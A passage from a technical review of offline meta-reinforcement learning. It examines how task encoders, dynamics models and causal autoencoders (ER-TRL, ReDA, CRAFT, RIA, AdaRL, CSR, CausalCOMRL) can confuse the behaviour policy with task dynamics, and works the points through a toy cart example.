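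We can compute ER-TRL's entropy term for the 80/20 carts by taking the variance of the generated pushes separately for each value of z. If z is the mass, the variance is 0.16 and the loss is 0.92. If z is the force, z determines the push, so the variance is zero apart from a constant of 0.00001 that ER-TRL adds for numerical stability, and the loss is 5.76. The term clearly favors the mass encoder over the force encoder. But a z that contains no information does best, with a variance of 0.25 and a loss of 0.69, and with separate pushes the ratio encoder scores as badly as the force encoder. The experiments also indicate that this term cannot work alone, since returns dropped sharply when FOCAL's loss was removed.

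When dynamics differ between tasks, ER-TRL has an advantage over CSRO because its generator receives the state, so its loss concerns only what z reveals about the action in that state. CSRO also penalises information about the state itself, which can be legitimate evidence about the task. For example, only a light cart might have been able to reach a certain speed. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues claim as another advantage that ER-TRL does not assume, as CSRO does, that z is Gaussian given the state and action. However, they do assume that the generated actions are Gaussian when they compute the entropy.

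The encoder, the GAN and the policy train in the same loop, so the meaning of z keeps changing while the policy learns to use it. *Scrutinize What We Ignore* examines this "task representation shift". The common belief is that such alternating updates improve the agent as long as the encoder maximises I(z; M), and the paper describes this belief as an intuition.

### Generating contexts with a misleading policy

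When each task has its own data-collection policy, another remedy is to run one policy in all the tasks. Jia and colleagues do this in simulation with ReDA, a method they designed for tasks that differ in dynamics.

ReDA first trains several dynamics models on each task's dataset to predict the next state from the current state and action. An additional policy, the adversary, then acts inside these models. Its only input is the state, so it follows the same policy in every task. The encoder learns to distinguish tasks using the contexts that the adversary generates. The adversary earns reward for making the tasks harder to distinguish, which is clear from the paper's text, although the printed reward formula has the opposite sign. ReDA alternates between training the two, so the encoder keeps training on the contexts that are hardest for it to classify. ReDA then freezes the encoder and trains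 the main policy on the original data.

This works well on the carts with the 80/20 pushes. Both models were trained on both pushes and can predict their effects, so when one adversary pushes both carts, the force no longer carries information about the mass. The force encoder fails and the ratio encoder is unaffected, with no penalty on information that z should contain.

The adversary's behaviour would be most confusing if it didn't push at all, but then the encoder would have nothing to learn from. Jia and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the ordinary task reward, to keep its behaviour relevant to the task. They also subtract an uncertainty penalty, based on how widely the dynamics models' predictions spread, because the models may be wrong about situations missing from the data.

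This safeguard causes problems when the two carts' pushes don't overlap. The heavy cart's model was trained only on a push of 2, so it must extrapolate to a push of 1. If its uncertainty estimate reflects this, the penalty steers the adversary away from the pushes that would break the link between force and mass. If not, the encoder may train on incorrect predictions of how the cart moves. ReDA can extend a partial overlap between datasets, but it has no data from which to create one.

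Jia and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on six sets of walker tasks, using contexts from policies absent from the training data. The average return was 1,557 without simulated data, 1,881 with a random policy acting in the models, and 2,310 with the full adversary. Roughly two fifths of the gain came from simulating a shared policy, and the rest came from choosing a misleading one. Removing the uncertainty penalty reduced the average to 1,945, while removing the task reward reduced it to 2,191.

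### Leaving actions out of the encoder

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) takes the simplest approach, leaving actions out of the encoder's input. The encoder in its method, CRAFT, reads only the sequence of states and rewards, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a five-dimensional z. During training, one network predicts the next reward from the state and z, and an optional second network predicts the next state from the state, the action and z. A further loss term keeps the distribution of z close to a standard Gaussian. The policy's training signal does not reach the encoder, which prevents z from adapting to what helps the policy in the short term. Unlike the offline methods, CRAFT collects new data throughout training.

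Without the force, the task encoder for the carts can only encode speed. With separate pushes, both carts always gain 1 in speed, so no context of any length can distinguish them. With 80/20 pushes, only the light cart ever gains 2 and only the heavy one ever gains 0.5, so a context of 25 transitions identifies the cart 99.6% of the time. But this rule depends on the policy that chose the pushes. If a new policy pushes the light cart with a force of 0.5, the cart gains 0.5 and the encoder mistakes it for the heavy one.

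Soufi Enavati and colleagues state the assumption that would rule this out. Given a long enough context, the next state and the reward must be predictable from the states alone, without the action. For the next state, though, such a prediction involves the policy:

```
p(s′ | past states) = Σₐ π(a | past states) · T(s′ | s, a)
```

The left side changes whenever π does, unless the action has little effect. So even when the actions are hidden from the encoder, the policy still shapes the states, and the encoder lacks the information it would need to correct for that influence.

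Soufi Enavati and colleagues defend the assumption for robot tasks like those in MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. There, the agent sends high-level movement commands that a controller turns into joint motions, and the reward depends mainly on whether the robot achieves its goal. They accept that the approach is limited in other domains. A benchmark that varies a robot's mass resembles the carts much more than it resembles MetaWorld.

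CRAFT succeeded in 69% of attempts on the ten kinds of manipulation task it was trained on and 19% on five new ones. VariBAD, whose encoder takes actions as input, managed 45% and 10%, and an extension of VariBAD called SDVT managed 66% and 24%. These results are weak evidence about the effect of removing actions, because CRAFT also replaces VariBAD's recurrent network with a transformer, and the same transformer was not tested with actions included. A version of CRAFT that also predicted next states did worse, at 58% and 18%. The best version therefore learned from rewards alone and was not directly trained to represent dynamics.

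### Does z still reveal the behaviour policy?

The most detailed measurement of what these encoders learn comes from *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning*. For each test task, the team encoded 1,000 transitions, fitted a regression from z to the true task factor on 80% of them, and measured the error on the rest. The test tasks lay both inside and outside the training range. For a flexible type of regression, the root mean squared errors on the families with different dynamics were:

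| Task factor | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | ER-TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 0.322 | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.215 |
| Hopper, friction | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.233 |
| Walker, mass | 0.281 | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| Walker, friction | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.355 | 0.330 |

These factors are multipliers between about 0.54 and 1.84, so always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 0.4. ER-TRL nearly halved that error for the hopper's mass but barely improved on guessing the average for the walker's friction. Adding CSRO's penalty to FOCAL clearly reduced the error in one of the four families, made almost no difference for the walker's mass, and slightly raised the error for the hopper's friction. UNICORN, which predicts outcomes and has no penalty on the behaviour part, beat CSRO in all four.

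The test measures how much z contains about the task, not whether the policy's trace is gone. The team trains and evaluates the regression on the same test tasks, so a spurious encoder can pass if the transitions come from each task's own expert. For the carts with separate pushes, a regression can predict the mass from the force without error. A direct test would hold the task fixed, change the policy and check whether z changes. Jia and colleagues' pendulum experiment comes closer because it supplied a context from a different policy under unchanged gravity, but it covered only two tasks.

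Indirect evidence comes from changing the source of the context and watching the return. The ER-TRL team tested each agent with contexts from the task's own dataset and then with contexts the agent collected itself. On their scale, a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. Averaged over the four families in which only the reward differs, and for tasks within the training range, the results were:

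| Method | Dataset contexts | Agent's own contexts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 77.4 | 65.0 | 12.4 |
| UNICORN | 77.3 | 63.3 | 14.0 |
| CSRO | 77.5 | 69.2 | 8.3 |
| ER-TRL | 85.9 | 75.1 | 10.8 |

FOCAL and CSRO give the clearest comparison, because CSRO adds its penalty to FOCAL's loss and both use the same networks and underlying learning algorithm. They have similar returns with familiar contexts, and the penalty removes about a third of the drop that occurs when the agent uses its own contexts. The rest of the drop may come from a remaining trace of the policy, or the agent's own contexts may contain less information about the task. ER-TRL has the highest returns in both columns, but its drop is only slightly smaller than FOCAL's. Most of its advantage is present with familiar contexts, so better resistance to context shift cannot be the main reason for it.

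### When does reducing context shift help?

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues expected their entropy term to matter most where the tasks call for different behaviour. They measured how far apart the expert policies within each task family were, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution of actions into another. The correlation between this distance and the improvement in return from the entropy term was 0.75 for tasks within the training range (p = 0.058) and 0.69 for tasks outside it (p = 0.086). These results come from at most eight families and are suggestive, but they fall short of the usual threshold for significance.

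The pattern makes sense for the carts. If both experts push in the same way, the mass can't be inferred from the force, so there is no shortcut to remove. The more their pushes differ, the better the shortcut works and the more removing it improves the encoder. But force and mass also become more correlated, so an independence penalty removes more true information.

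## How do dynamics models find what changed when environments carry no labels?

The methods above use a separate dataset for each task, so the task behind each transition is known. Sometimes these labels are unavailable. For example, patients may respond differently to the same treatment, but it is hard to label which of them share the same dynamics. *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Gong and Tao, 2022) studies this setting. The training data contains trajectories from several environments, with no labels showing which environment produced each one. The learner can use only the fact that all steps in a trajectory come from the same environment.

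Most work on this problem is model-based, meaning the agent learns a model that predicts the next state and uses it to plan. The agent collects its own training data, using the same planner in every environment. Its actions therefore identify the environment less reliably than actions do in offline datasets with a separate expert for each task. But the learned task representation z can still encode other irrelevant features of a trajectory.

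### Learning z by predicting later states

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called CaDM from three networks. An encoder turns the last few steps into z. A forward model f predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z, and a backward model b predicts the current state from the next one. All three networks train on the same loss, where β sets the weight of backward prediction:

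```
loss = average over the next M steps of
       [ − log f(s′ | s, a, z) − β · log b(s | s′, a, z) ]
```

The encoder computes z from earlier steps than the ones z helps to predict, so copying an outcome into z, as the speed encoder did in the cart example, does little to improve the predictions. The encoder also receives changes in the state instead of the states. For the carts, its input would be the push and the gain in speed, which is all the ratio encoder needs.

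To choose an action, the agent samples many action sequences, predicts their results with the forward model and refines the best ones. It then takes the first action and plans again. Planning this way requires a known reward function.

Lee and colleagues tested CaDM on Half-Cheetah with physical parameters moderately outside the training range. A plain dynamics model had a return of 1,027. Feeding the past steps directly into that model lowered the return to 761, while adding CaDM's encoder raised it to 1,556. They also plotted z for CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and environments with different parameters formed clearly separate groups.

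### Why z may not cluster by environment

When Guo and colleagues made a similar plot for a pendulum, CaDM's z did not form clear clusters. They also grouped the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the groups with the true environments. CaDM's scores on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, ranged from 0.69 for a runner with one disabled joint to 0.01 for the hopper. The two papers plotted different systems, so their results don't contradict each other.

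Guo and colleagues attribute this to z also storing past states and actions that have nothing to do with the dynamics. The prediction loss allows z to store them. Suppose a cart's z holds its mass and the most recent push. The forward model can ignore the push and predict just as well, but two segments from the same cart will have different vectors if their pushes differ. With limited training data, the model may instead use the push, which can make it less accurate in new environments.

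Poor clustering is only indirect evidence for this explanation. Vectors also scatter if the encoder never extracted the mass, so the hopper's score of 0.01 could have either cause.

### Grouping trajectories by their predictions

The relational intervention approach, RIA, keeps the forward prediction loss and adds a relational head, a small network h that takes two vectors and outputs their similarity between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the target is 1 if the vectors come from segments of the same trajectory and 0 if they come from different trajectories. This discourages z from storing anything that changes during a trajectory, such as the latest push. But it also separates the vectors of two trajectories from the same environment.

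RIA therefore replaces the target of 0 with an estimate of how alike the two environments are. It takes a batch of N observed states and actions, predicts each next state twice, once with each trajectory's vector, and averages the difference:

```
d = (1/N) · Σ | f(sᵢ, aᵢ, z₁) − f(sᵢ, aᵢ, z₂) |
w = exp(−d / β)

relation loss = − t · log h(z₁, z₂) − (1 − t) · log(1 − h(z₁, z₂))
t = 1 for the same trajectory, w for different trajectories
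```

Here β is a separate constant, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.6. They also scale d by its variance within the batch, so that the same β works for robots with different states. Another loss term reduces d between segments of the same trajectory.

To compute w for the two carts without the scaling, suppose z is the mass, the model has learned v′ = v + a/z, and half the pushes in the batch are 1 and half are 2. Replacing the light cart's z with the heavy cart's changes the predicted gain in velocity from 1 to 0.5 for a push of 1, and from 2 to 1 for a push of 2. The average difference is d = 0.75, so w = exp(−0.75/0.6) ≈ 0.29. Two runs of the light cart give d = 0 and w = 1, while the light cart and a third cart of mass 1.1 give w ≈ 0.80. The loss is lowest when h outputs its target, so h learns to rate similar carts as similar.

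The clustering scores improved:

| Environments | CaDM | RIA without w | RIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.516 | 0.760 | 0.937 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.312 |
| Half-Cheetah with a disabled joint | 0.686 | not reported | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 0.010 | not reported | 0.049 |
| Slim Humanoid | 0.027 | not reported | 0.037 |

Guo and colleagues tested RIA without w in two families, where grouping by trajectory produced almost 60% of the improvement over CaDM. On the hopper and the humanoid, even the full RIA method scored close to chance.

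RIA had the highest returns in its comparison, but good clusters don't seem to be necessary for high returns. TMCL, which trains several prediction heads and picks one for each new environment, clustered worse than CaDM in all five families but still had higher returns. Guo and colleagues explain that TMCL separates environments by prediction head, not by z.

### Is w based on a causal effect?

Guo and colleagues describe d as an average controlled direct effect. In causal inference, this is the effect of changing one variable while holding fixed the other variables through which it might act. They start from the interventions do(z = z₁) and do(z = z₂) at a fixed state and action. They then replace these interventions with conditional predictions, because no arrow enters z in their causal graph.

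That is true of the real environment factor. A cart's past speeds and pushes don't change its mass. But RIA computes its z from past states and actions, so the graph for the estimate is different:

```
mass                              →  past states, next state
past states, past actions         →  z
current state, current action     →  next state
```

The mass is a confounder. It influences both z and the next state, so the two are associated even though z has no effect on the cart. If someone replaced the light cart's z with the heavy cart's and applied the same push, the real cart would move as before. The controlled direct effect of the estimated z on the real next state is therefore zero, while d is 0.75.

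The replacement is legitimate within the model, where changing the input z does change the output, so d measures how differently the model predicts under two vectors. That makes d a sensible basis for grouping trajectories. Like CORRO, it compares predictions at the same states and actions, so a trajectory doesn't look unusual merely because it visited unusual states. But d doesn't show that z contains a cause.

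With the average-force encoder, a good forward model trained on the 80/20 data learns to predict each cart's motion from its average force. Swapping the two averages gives nearly the same d as swapping the true masses, and so nearly the same w. RIA therefore cannot use d to detect that the average-force encoder would fail under a new policy.

If the two carts' pushes are fully separate, the model can predict perfectly without z. Then d = 0 and w = 1, so RIA wrongly treats the carts as the same environment. RIA's experiments use a shared planner, which makes such data less likely, but the planner uses z and so may still act differently in different environments.

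### Learning which variables a change affects

A vector that separates environments doesn't tell us which parts of the dynamics differ. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, add this information with a graph. Each environment k has a short vector of change factors, θₖ, that stays constant within the environment. Each state variable has its own equation:

```
sᵢ′ = fᵢ( cᵢ ⊙ s,  cᵢᵃ · a,  cᵢᶿ ⊙ θₖ,  noise )
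```

The c's are masks of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a zero removes the corresponding input from the equation. Similar equations describe the reward and, if the agent sees images, the observations. All environments share the functions and masks, and only θₖ differs.

Suppose we also record the cart's position x, so that x′ = x + v and v′ = v + a/m. The mass m and the push a have a mask of 1 in the equation for speed and 0 in the equation for position. If the reward depends only on speed, the policy needs the speed and the mass but not the position. Huang and colleagues find the minimal set of variables a policy needs by working backwards from the reward. They keep every state variable that affects the reward, then every state variable that affects one already kept, and finally the change factors that affect the reward or any kept variable. In their version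 of the video game Pong, the policy needs to know how far the image is rotated but not how noisy it is.

During training, AdaRL still uses a label for which environment each trajectory came from, though not for what differs between environments. This index lets it locate changes. For the carts, the next position doesn't depend on the index once x and v are known, so the mass has no direct effect on position, but the next speed still depends on the index when v and a are known, so something in the equation for speed must have changed.

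Huang and colleagues prove that such tests identify the masks when the states are fully observed and the data are faithful, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it and not because two effects happen to cancel. The carts with separate pushes violate faithfulness because the stronger push exactly cancels the greater mass, so the gain in speed appears to depend on neither. AdaRL avoids this particular problem by collecting its training data with a random policy in every environment. In practice, it learns the masks together with the rest of the model, using penalties that favour few connections and small differences between environments.

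### Estimating only the change factor

In a new environment, AdaRL freezes the model and the policy, collects a few trajectories and adjusts θ until the model fits them. It then gives the fitted θ to the policy without further policy training. For a new cart, the frozen equation would be v′ = v + a/θ. If a push of 1 raises the speed by 0.67, the best fit is θ = 1/0.67 ≈ 1.5.

With fully observed states, this procedure also avoids the task encoders' problem of confusing the policy's behavior with the environment's dynamics. Suppose the policy in the new environment always pushes the light cart with force 2. The average-force encoder encodes it as the heavy cart, but fitting θ to the observed gain of 2 gives the correct mass, 1. The policy affects the estimate only through which states and actions it tries. The fit relies on the frozen equation being correct, so spurious features in the original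 model can still cause errors.

Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on CartPole with new values of gravity, cart mass or both, some outside the training range. They estimated θ from 20, 50 or 10,000 samples and compared AdaRL with a version without masks. Averaged over six test conditions with fully observed states, the masks raised the score by 23% with 20 samples, 17% with 50 and 14% with 10,000. Knowing the structure apparently helps most when data are scarce, although the scores varied widely between runs. With 50 samples, the version without masks performed about as well as PEARL.

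In the CartPole experiments with images, the learned θ varied roughly linearly with gravity and monotonically but not linearly with mass. This is reasonable because a policy can use any consistent scale.

### When the model lacks a variable

Adjusting θ isn't enough if the new environment contains something the model has no variable for, such as a new kind of enemy in a game. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, extended AdaRL's approach to such cases. Their method, CSR, learns from images and meets its tasks one after another. In each new task it goes through up to three steps:

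1. It adjusts only θ and measures the prediction error. If the error falls below the final error from the first task, it keeps the existing model and policy.
2. Otherwise, it adds state variables. One version searches for the right number by trial and error, with a reward for better predictions and a small penalty for each added variable.
3. It removes variables that the learned masks show to be unnecessary, while retraining the model and policy.

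Yang and colleagues tried this on four CartPole tasks with a maximum score of 500. The second task changed mass and gravity, the third added friction between the cart and its track, and the fourth added new actions. The friction changed every five steps, so a constant θ could not represent it. CSR scored 500 on all four tasks, while AdaRL scored 468, 410 and 408 on the last three. New variables probably explain part of the difference in the third task. They are less likely to explain the difference in the second, where adjusting θ should have been enough.

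Although CSR can adapt by adjusting a few numbers, it still needs a lot of data. In CartPole, it took 2,000 steps to adapt to the second task and 10,000 for the fourth. Yang and colleagues also found the search for new variables very time-consuming, because every option requires training a larger model.

### When is the change factor identifiable?

CSR learns its state variables from images, so both the state variables and θ have to be identifiable. For the state variables, Yang and colleagues require that they are independent of one another given the previous state, and that the previous state affects each one in a sufficiently different way. The states must also be recoverable from the observations and rewards.

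For θ, their theorem applies only to dynamics of the form

```
s′ = A·s + B·a + C·θ + noise
```

A must be invertible, the columns of C must be linearly independent, and the starting state must be known. A steady wind that adds the same amount to a cart's speed at every step fits this form. If a sloping track also adds a constant amount to the speed, the columns of C are no longer independent, and we can recover only the combined effect of wind and slope.

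Mass does not fit the form even in the toy example, v′ = v + a/m, because it changes the effect of the push instead of adding a separate amount. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the changes in mass that CSR and most of the robot benchmarks use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear case is open. In their nonlinear simulations, the learned θ still rose or fell steadily with the true value, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the general result.

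The proof also doesn't establish the full theorem when θ has several dimensions. The theorem states that each factor is identifiable separately, but the proof shows only that the learned factors can be converted back into the true ones. Suppose a cart moves in two directions, and winds w₁ and w₂ add to its speed in each. A model could store w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ instead, then recover each wind by adding or subtracting these numbers and halving the result. It would make identical predictions and satisfy the conditions on A and C, yet neither learned factor would correspond to a single wind. CSR's preference for few connections, which the proof doesn't use, could rule out this particular mixture, since the true model needs two connections from θ to the speeds and the mixed model needs four.

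Most earlier identifiability results for latent dynamics cover only the hidden states. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) extends identifiability to the hidden environment variable and the dynamics function itself. A related question for task encoders is whether z separates the factors, but they have to infer z from a context.

### What masks and prediction errors can miss

Later models still use masks, but some adapt much more than the handful of numbers AdaRL estimates. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns which hidden variables affect the observations and rewards. For new combinations of familiar components, it adjusts the task encoder, the representation and transition models, the masks and the policy.

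A correct mask can also limit the damage from a change without helping the model predict what changed. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested a learned mask on two kinds of change with the same share of unfamiliar inputs. The mask made no difference on one. On the other, in which the states of some doors were swapped, the error was about 150 times lower with the mask, mostly because the comparison model got much worse. None of the models predicted the doors correctly, and the mask only kept that mistake from spreading to predictions about the agents.

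CSR uses prediction error to check whether its model is still adequate, but it assumes that θ stays constant within a task. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) also uses prediction error to detect sudden changes over time. When the error indicates a change, the agent discards outdated experience but keeps its learned representation.

A dynamics model can detect a change only if the change affects what the agent observes. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies changes that don't alter the trajectories under the current policy. For example, if a cart's brakes fail but the policy never brakes, the prediction error stays the same. The agent would have to try the brakes to discover the fault.

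A visible change may have several explanations. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads three times in four. Something might be turning over half of the tails and leaving the heads alone, or turning over all the tails and half of the heads, and the results would look the same. In the paper's theoretical framework, the agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible changes, and updates it after every observation. The agent can then plan without first settling on one explanation, as long as its list of possible changes includes the right one.

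## How does a causal autoencoder build a task representation?

AdaRL and CSR use a causal graph to describe how an environment's variables affect one another from one step to the next. A causal autoencoder puts the graph inside the task encoder, between the network that reads the context and the vector z that the policy receives. Researchers first developed this design for images. *CausalCOMRL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to offline meta-reinforcement learning to try to keep spurious correlations out of z.

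### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input x into a short vector z and a decoder that rebuilds x from z. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z, and the decoder receives a random sample from that Gaussian distribution. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the data:

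```
ELBO = average of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )
```

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q lies from a prior p, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Storing information about x in z moves q away from the prior, so this term penalizes it.

A VAE's usual prior doesn't change when rotated, so a VAE can mix factors, just as a dynamics model can. If it stores a cart's mass and the friction of its track as two numbers, it could rotate the pair by 45 degrees and have its decoder rotate them back, without changing the fit. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves more generally that the model is not identifiable if the prior is the same for every input. To fix this, it proposes a prior that depends on an additional observed variable,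 u, which can be a label or something as simple as the time of the observation.

### CausalVAE

*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses such a prior for images whose factors cause one another. In its main example, the angles of a pendulum and a light determine the position and length of a shadow, so a model that forces these four factors to be independent misrepresents the scene.

The encoder in CausalVAE first outputs a noise vector ε with one entry per factor. A causal layer then computes the factors themselves by adding the effects of each factor's causes to its noise:

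```
z = Aᵀz + ε,   so   z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ ε
```

The matrix A represents the graph, and its entry in row j and column i gives the strength of factor j's effect on factor i. Another network, the mask layer, recomputes each factor from its causes, so a user can set one factor by hand and decode the result. Setting the pendulum's angle also moves the shadow, but setting the shadow's position does not move the pendulum.

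The simulator that draws each training image also supplies a label uᵢ for every factor. The prior for zᵢ is a Gaussian centred on uᵢ, which ties each entry of z to one named factor.

Yang, Liu and colleagues measured how closely z followed the labels, using a dependence score from 0 to 100. On the pendulum images, CausalVAE scored 95.1. A model with the labels but no causal layer scored 93.8, and a version of CausalVAE with neither the labels nor the mask layer scored 21.2. On images of water flowing from a cup, the model without a causal layer scored slightly higher than CausalVAE (75.5 against 72.1). The labels therefore account for nearly all of the alignment. The causal layers helped with interventions. Without them, changing the entry for an effect sometimes left the whole image unchanged.

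Later work still uses labels. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) calls supervision critical for aligning a latent space with the true factors, and *FlexCausal* (2026) takes both data and labels as input.

### CausalCOMRL step by step

CausalCOMRL replaces the image with a context and has no mask layer. Its encoder reads the context and an auxiliary variable u and outputs ε, the causal layer turns ε into z, and the decoder rebuilds the context from z. After a million training steps, Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a policy on z with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This avoids the task representation shift that can occur when the encoder and policy train together.

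A graph with three variables shows what the causal layer computes. Let variable 1 affect variable 2 with weight 2, and variable 2 affect variable 3 with weight 0.5. If ε = (1, 0, 1), then

```
z₁ = 1
z₂ = 2 · z₁ + 0 = 2
z₃ = 0.5 · z₂ + 1 = 2
```

so z = (1, 2, 2). The second variable has no noise of its own and takes its whole value from the first.

Zhang and colleagues train the encoder, graph and decoder together on a weighted sum of losses. The first is the negative ELBO, with separate KL terms for ε and z, as in CausalVAE. The prior for ε is the usual Gaussian around 0, while the prior for z depends on u. Two further losses concern the graph:

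```
acyclicity:         tr[ (I + (c/n) · A∘A)ⁿ ] − n
task information:   ‖ u − σ(Aᵀu) ‖²
```

Here n is the number of variables, c is a constant, A∘A squares each entry of A, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The remaining losses are InfoNCE, which is a contrastive loss, and a triplet loss. Both are intended to make different tasks easier to tell apart.

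The acyclicity loss is zero exactly when no chain of effects leads back to its starting point, which is the case in the example. If variable 3 also affected variable 1 with weight 1, the loss would be about 7.1, using the paper's value of c = 4. With this particular loop, the causal layer's equations would also have no solution for most values of ε, because each variable would depend on itself with a total strength of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.

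The paper reports higher returns than three earlier methods on most of its benchmarks. The header of the 2025 preprint includes the journal name Nuclear Physics B, probably left over from a template. A machine-generated Spanish summary titled *COMRL causal*, on a website of the publisher JoVE, suggests that a journal has since published the work. The summary lists components and conclusions that match those in the preprint, but it doesn't include the journal's name.

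### The causal layer discards nothing

For any acyclic graph, we can recover ε from z by subtracting the effects of its causes from each variable. In the example, ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 2 − 2 · 1 = 0 and ε₃ = 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 1. If we number the variables so that causes come before their effects, the matrix I − Aᵀ has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1 and it has an inverse.

The vectors ε and z therefore contain the same information, including about the task and the behaviour policy. For example, if ε reveals which expert pushed the cart, so does z. The policy network can also undo the causal layer, because its first step multiplies z by a matrix of learned weights.

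Reconstruction can't determine the graph either. If we set A to zero in any trained model and let the encoder output the old z directly, the decoder receives the same vector and rebuilds the context equally well. In an appendix, Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their causal layer alone identifies A only up to a class of linearly equivalent graphs. They rely on the nonlinear mask layer and the labels to identify the true graph, but CausalCOMRL has no mask layer.

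The causal layer can still influence training by changing distances. In the example, increasing ε₁ by 1 changes z by (1, 2, 1), a squared distance of 6, while increasing ε₃ by 1 changes z by a squared distance of only 1. The layer also shrinks some distances, so that two contexts whose ε differs by (1, −2, 0) are a squared distance of 5 apart before the layer and 1 apart after it. A loss based on distances in z therefore gives more weight to some features of the context than to others.

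The graph also affects the KL terms. With the edges in place, an ε of (1, 0, 1) produces z = (1, 2, 2). Without them, ε would have to be (1, 2, 2), which is much further from the prior's mean of 0 (a squared distance of 9 instead of 2). The prior on ε therefore favours graphs in which causes explain their effects. But random variation in ε also spreads along the edges, which makes it harder to match z to its own prior, so training has to balance the two effects.

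These effects might help training find a better encoder. But the layer itself removes nothing, so any separation of task-relevant from spurious features has to come from the losses and the priors.

### Do the losses remove the trace of the behaviour policy?

CausalCOMRL's reconstruction loss works against removing spurious features. The decoder must reconstruct the whole context, including the states and actions, from z alone. As with any full reconstruction, this rewards the encoder for storing the policy's choices in z as well as the mass.

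A real context has many transitions and z has only 16 numbers, so z can't store every action. A useful summary of that size would probably include the average push, which is all that the average-force encoder outputs. The KL terms penalize stored information, but the prior on ε makes the penalty the same for a bit about the mass as for a bit about the policy.

Cong, Yu and Lan (2026), in *CATAL*, avoid this incentive by using outcome prediction instead.

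The task-information loss comes from CausalVAE, where it trains the graph to fit the relations among the labels. CausalVAE uses the logistic function σ because its labels are binary. States, actions and rewards aren't binary, so using σ here can distort the graph. Suppose u = (1, 2, 2), which fits the example graph well, since the second value is twice the first and the third is half the second plus noise. The loss is 3.11. If we make both edges ten times stronger, the loss drops to 2.25, because σ never exceeds 1 and larger weights bring its output closer to 1. Rescaling u to lie between 0 and 1 would reduce the problem, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

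They justify this loss by saying it ensures that different tasks correspond to different causal graphs. However, their model uses a single learned matrix A for every task, so tasks can differ in ε and z but not in the graph.

The InfoNCE and triplet losses are meant to increase the information that z carries about the task, the same quantity that Li and colleagues found underlies the earlier context-based methods. InfoNCE has the same form as CORRO's loss. It compares z with a vector z′ from another context of the same task and with vectors z* that should come from other tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with such contexts, the loss yields a lower bound on I(z; M). In training, though, z* comes from a copy of the original context with random noise added. This copy still describes the same task, so the proof doesn't apply. An encoder could minimise the loss by giving every clean context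 one vector and every noisy context the opposite vector, and z would then contain no information about the task.

CORRO's noise changed only the reward, so an encoder needed the reward to detect it. But when noise affects the whole context, an encoder can detect it from the actions alone.

The triplet loss does compare real tasks:

```
max( 0,  ‖z − z′‖² − ‖z − z°‖² + exp(−‖z − z′‖²) )
```

Here z° comes from a different training task. The loss is zero when contexts of the same task are sufficiently closer to each other than to contexts of other tasks. With 80/20 pushes and one transition per context, the loss averages 0 for the ratio encoder and 0.44 for the force encoder, so it correctly favours the ratio encoder. With separate pushes, both encoders score 0, and they would also tie on any other task-discrimination loss.

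An additional term is supposed to push apart the two tasks that are hardest to distinguish. As printed, the formula uses the largest distance between tasks instead of the smallest, so it would push apart the pair that is already easiest to distinguish. This may be a misprint.

Zhang and colleagues plot z for the test tasks in two dimensions as evidence that the encoder works. CausalCOMRL's vectors form tighter, more clearly separated groups than those of PEARL, FOCAL and CORRO. But the transitions for each test task come from that task's own replay buffer, so grouping them by task also groups them by behaviour policy. An encoder that relied on differences between the policies could produce the same plot. Papers by Cong and colleagues and by Jeong and colleagues cite CausalCOMRL but don't use it as a baseline, so they provide no independent check.

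### A causal graph can include spurious features

Zhang and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a mistaken link between parts of a task that arises from a common cause, or confounder. In their example, a walking robot receives high rewards when its upper body tilts a certain way, but only because of its initial speed or balance. A representation that links tilt to reward may mislead the policy when the starting conditions change. Their graph is meant to replace such links with causal ones among states, actions and rewards.

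That is a different goal from separating the task from the behaviour policy. For the carts, the correct graph of the training data is

```
mass        →  push, gain in speed
push        →  gain in speed
```

The arrow from mass to push is correct for these data, but it also makes the force a spurious feature. A method that recovered this graph perfectly would still have to learn which arrows depend on the policy, and a dataset with one expert per task doesn't contain that information.

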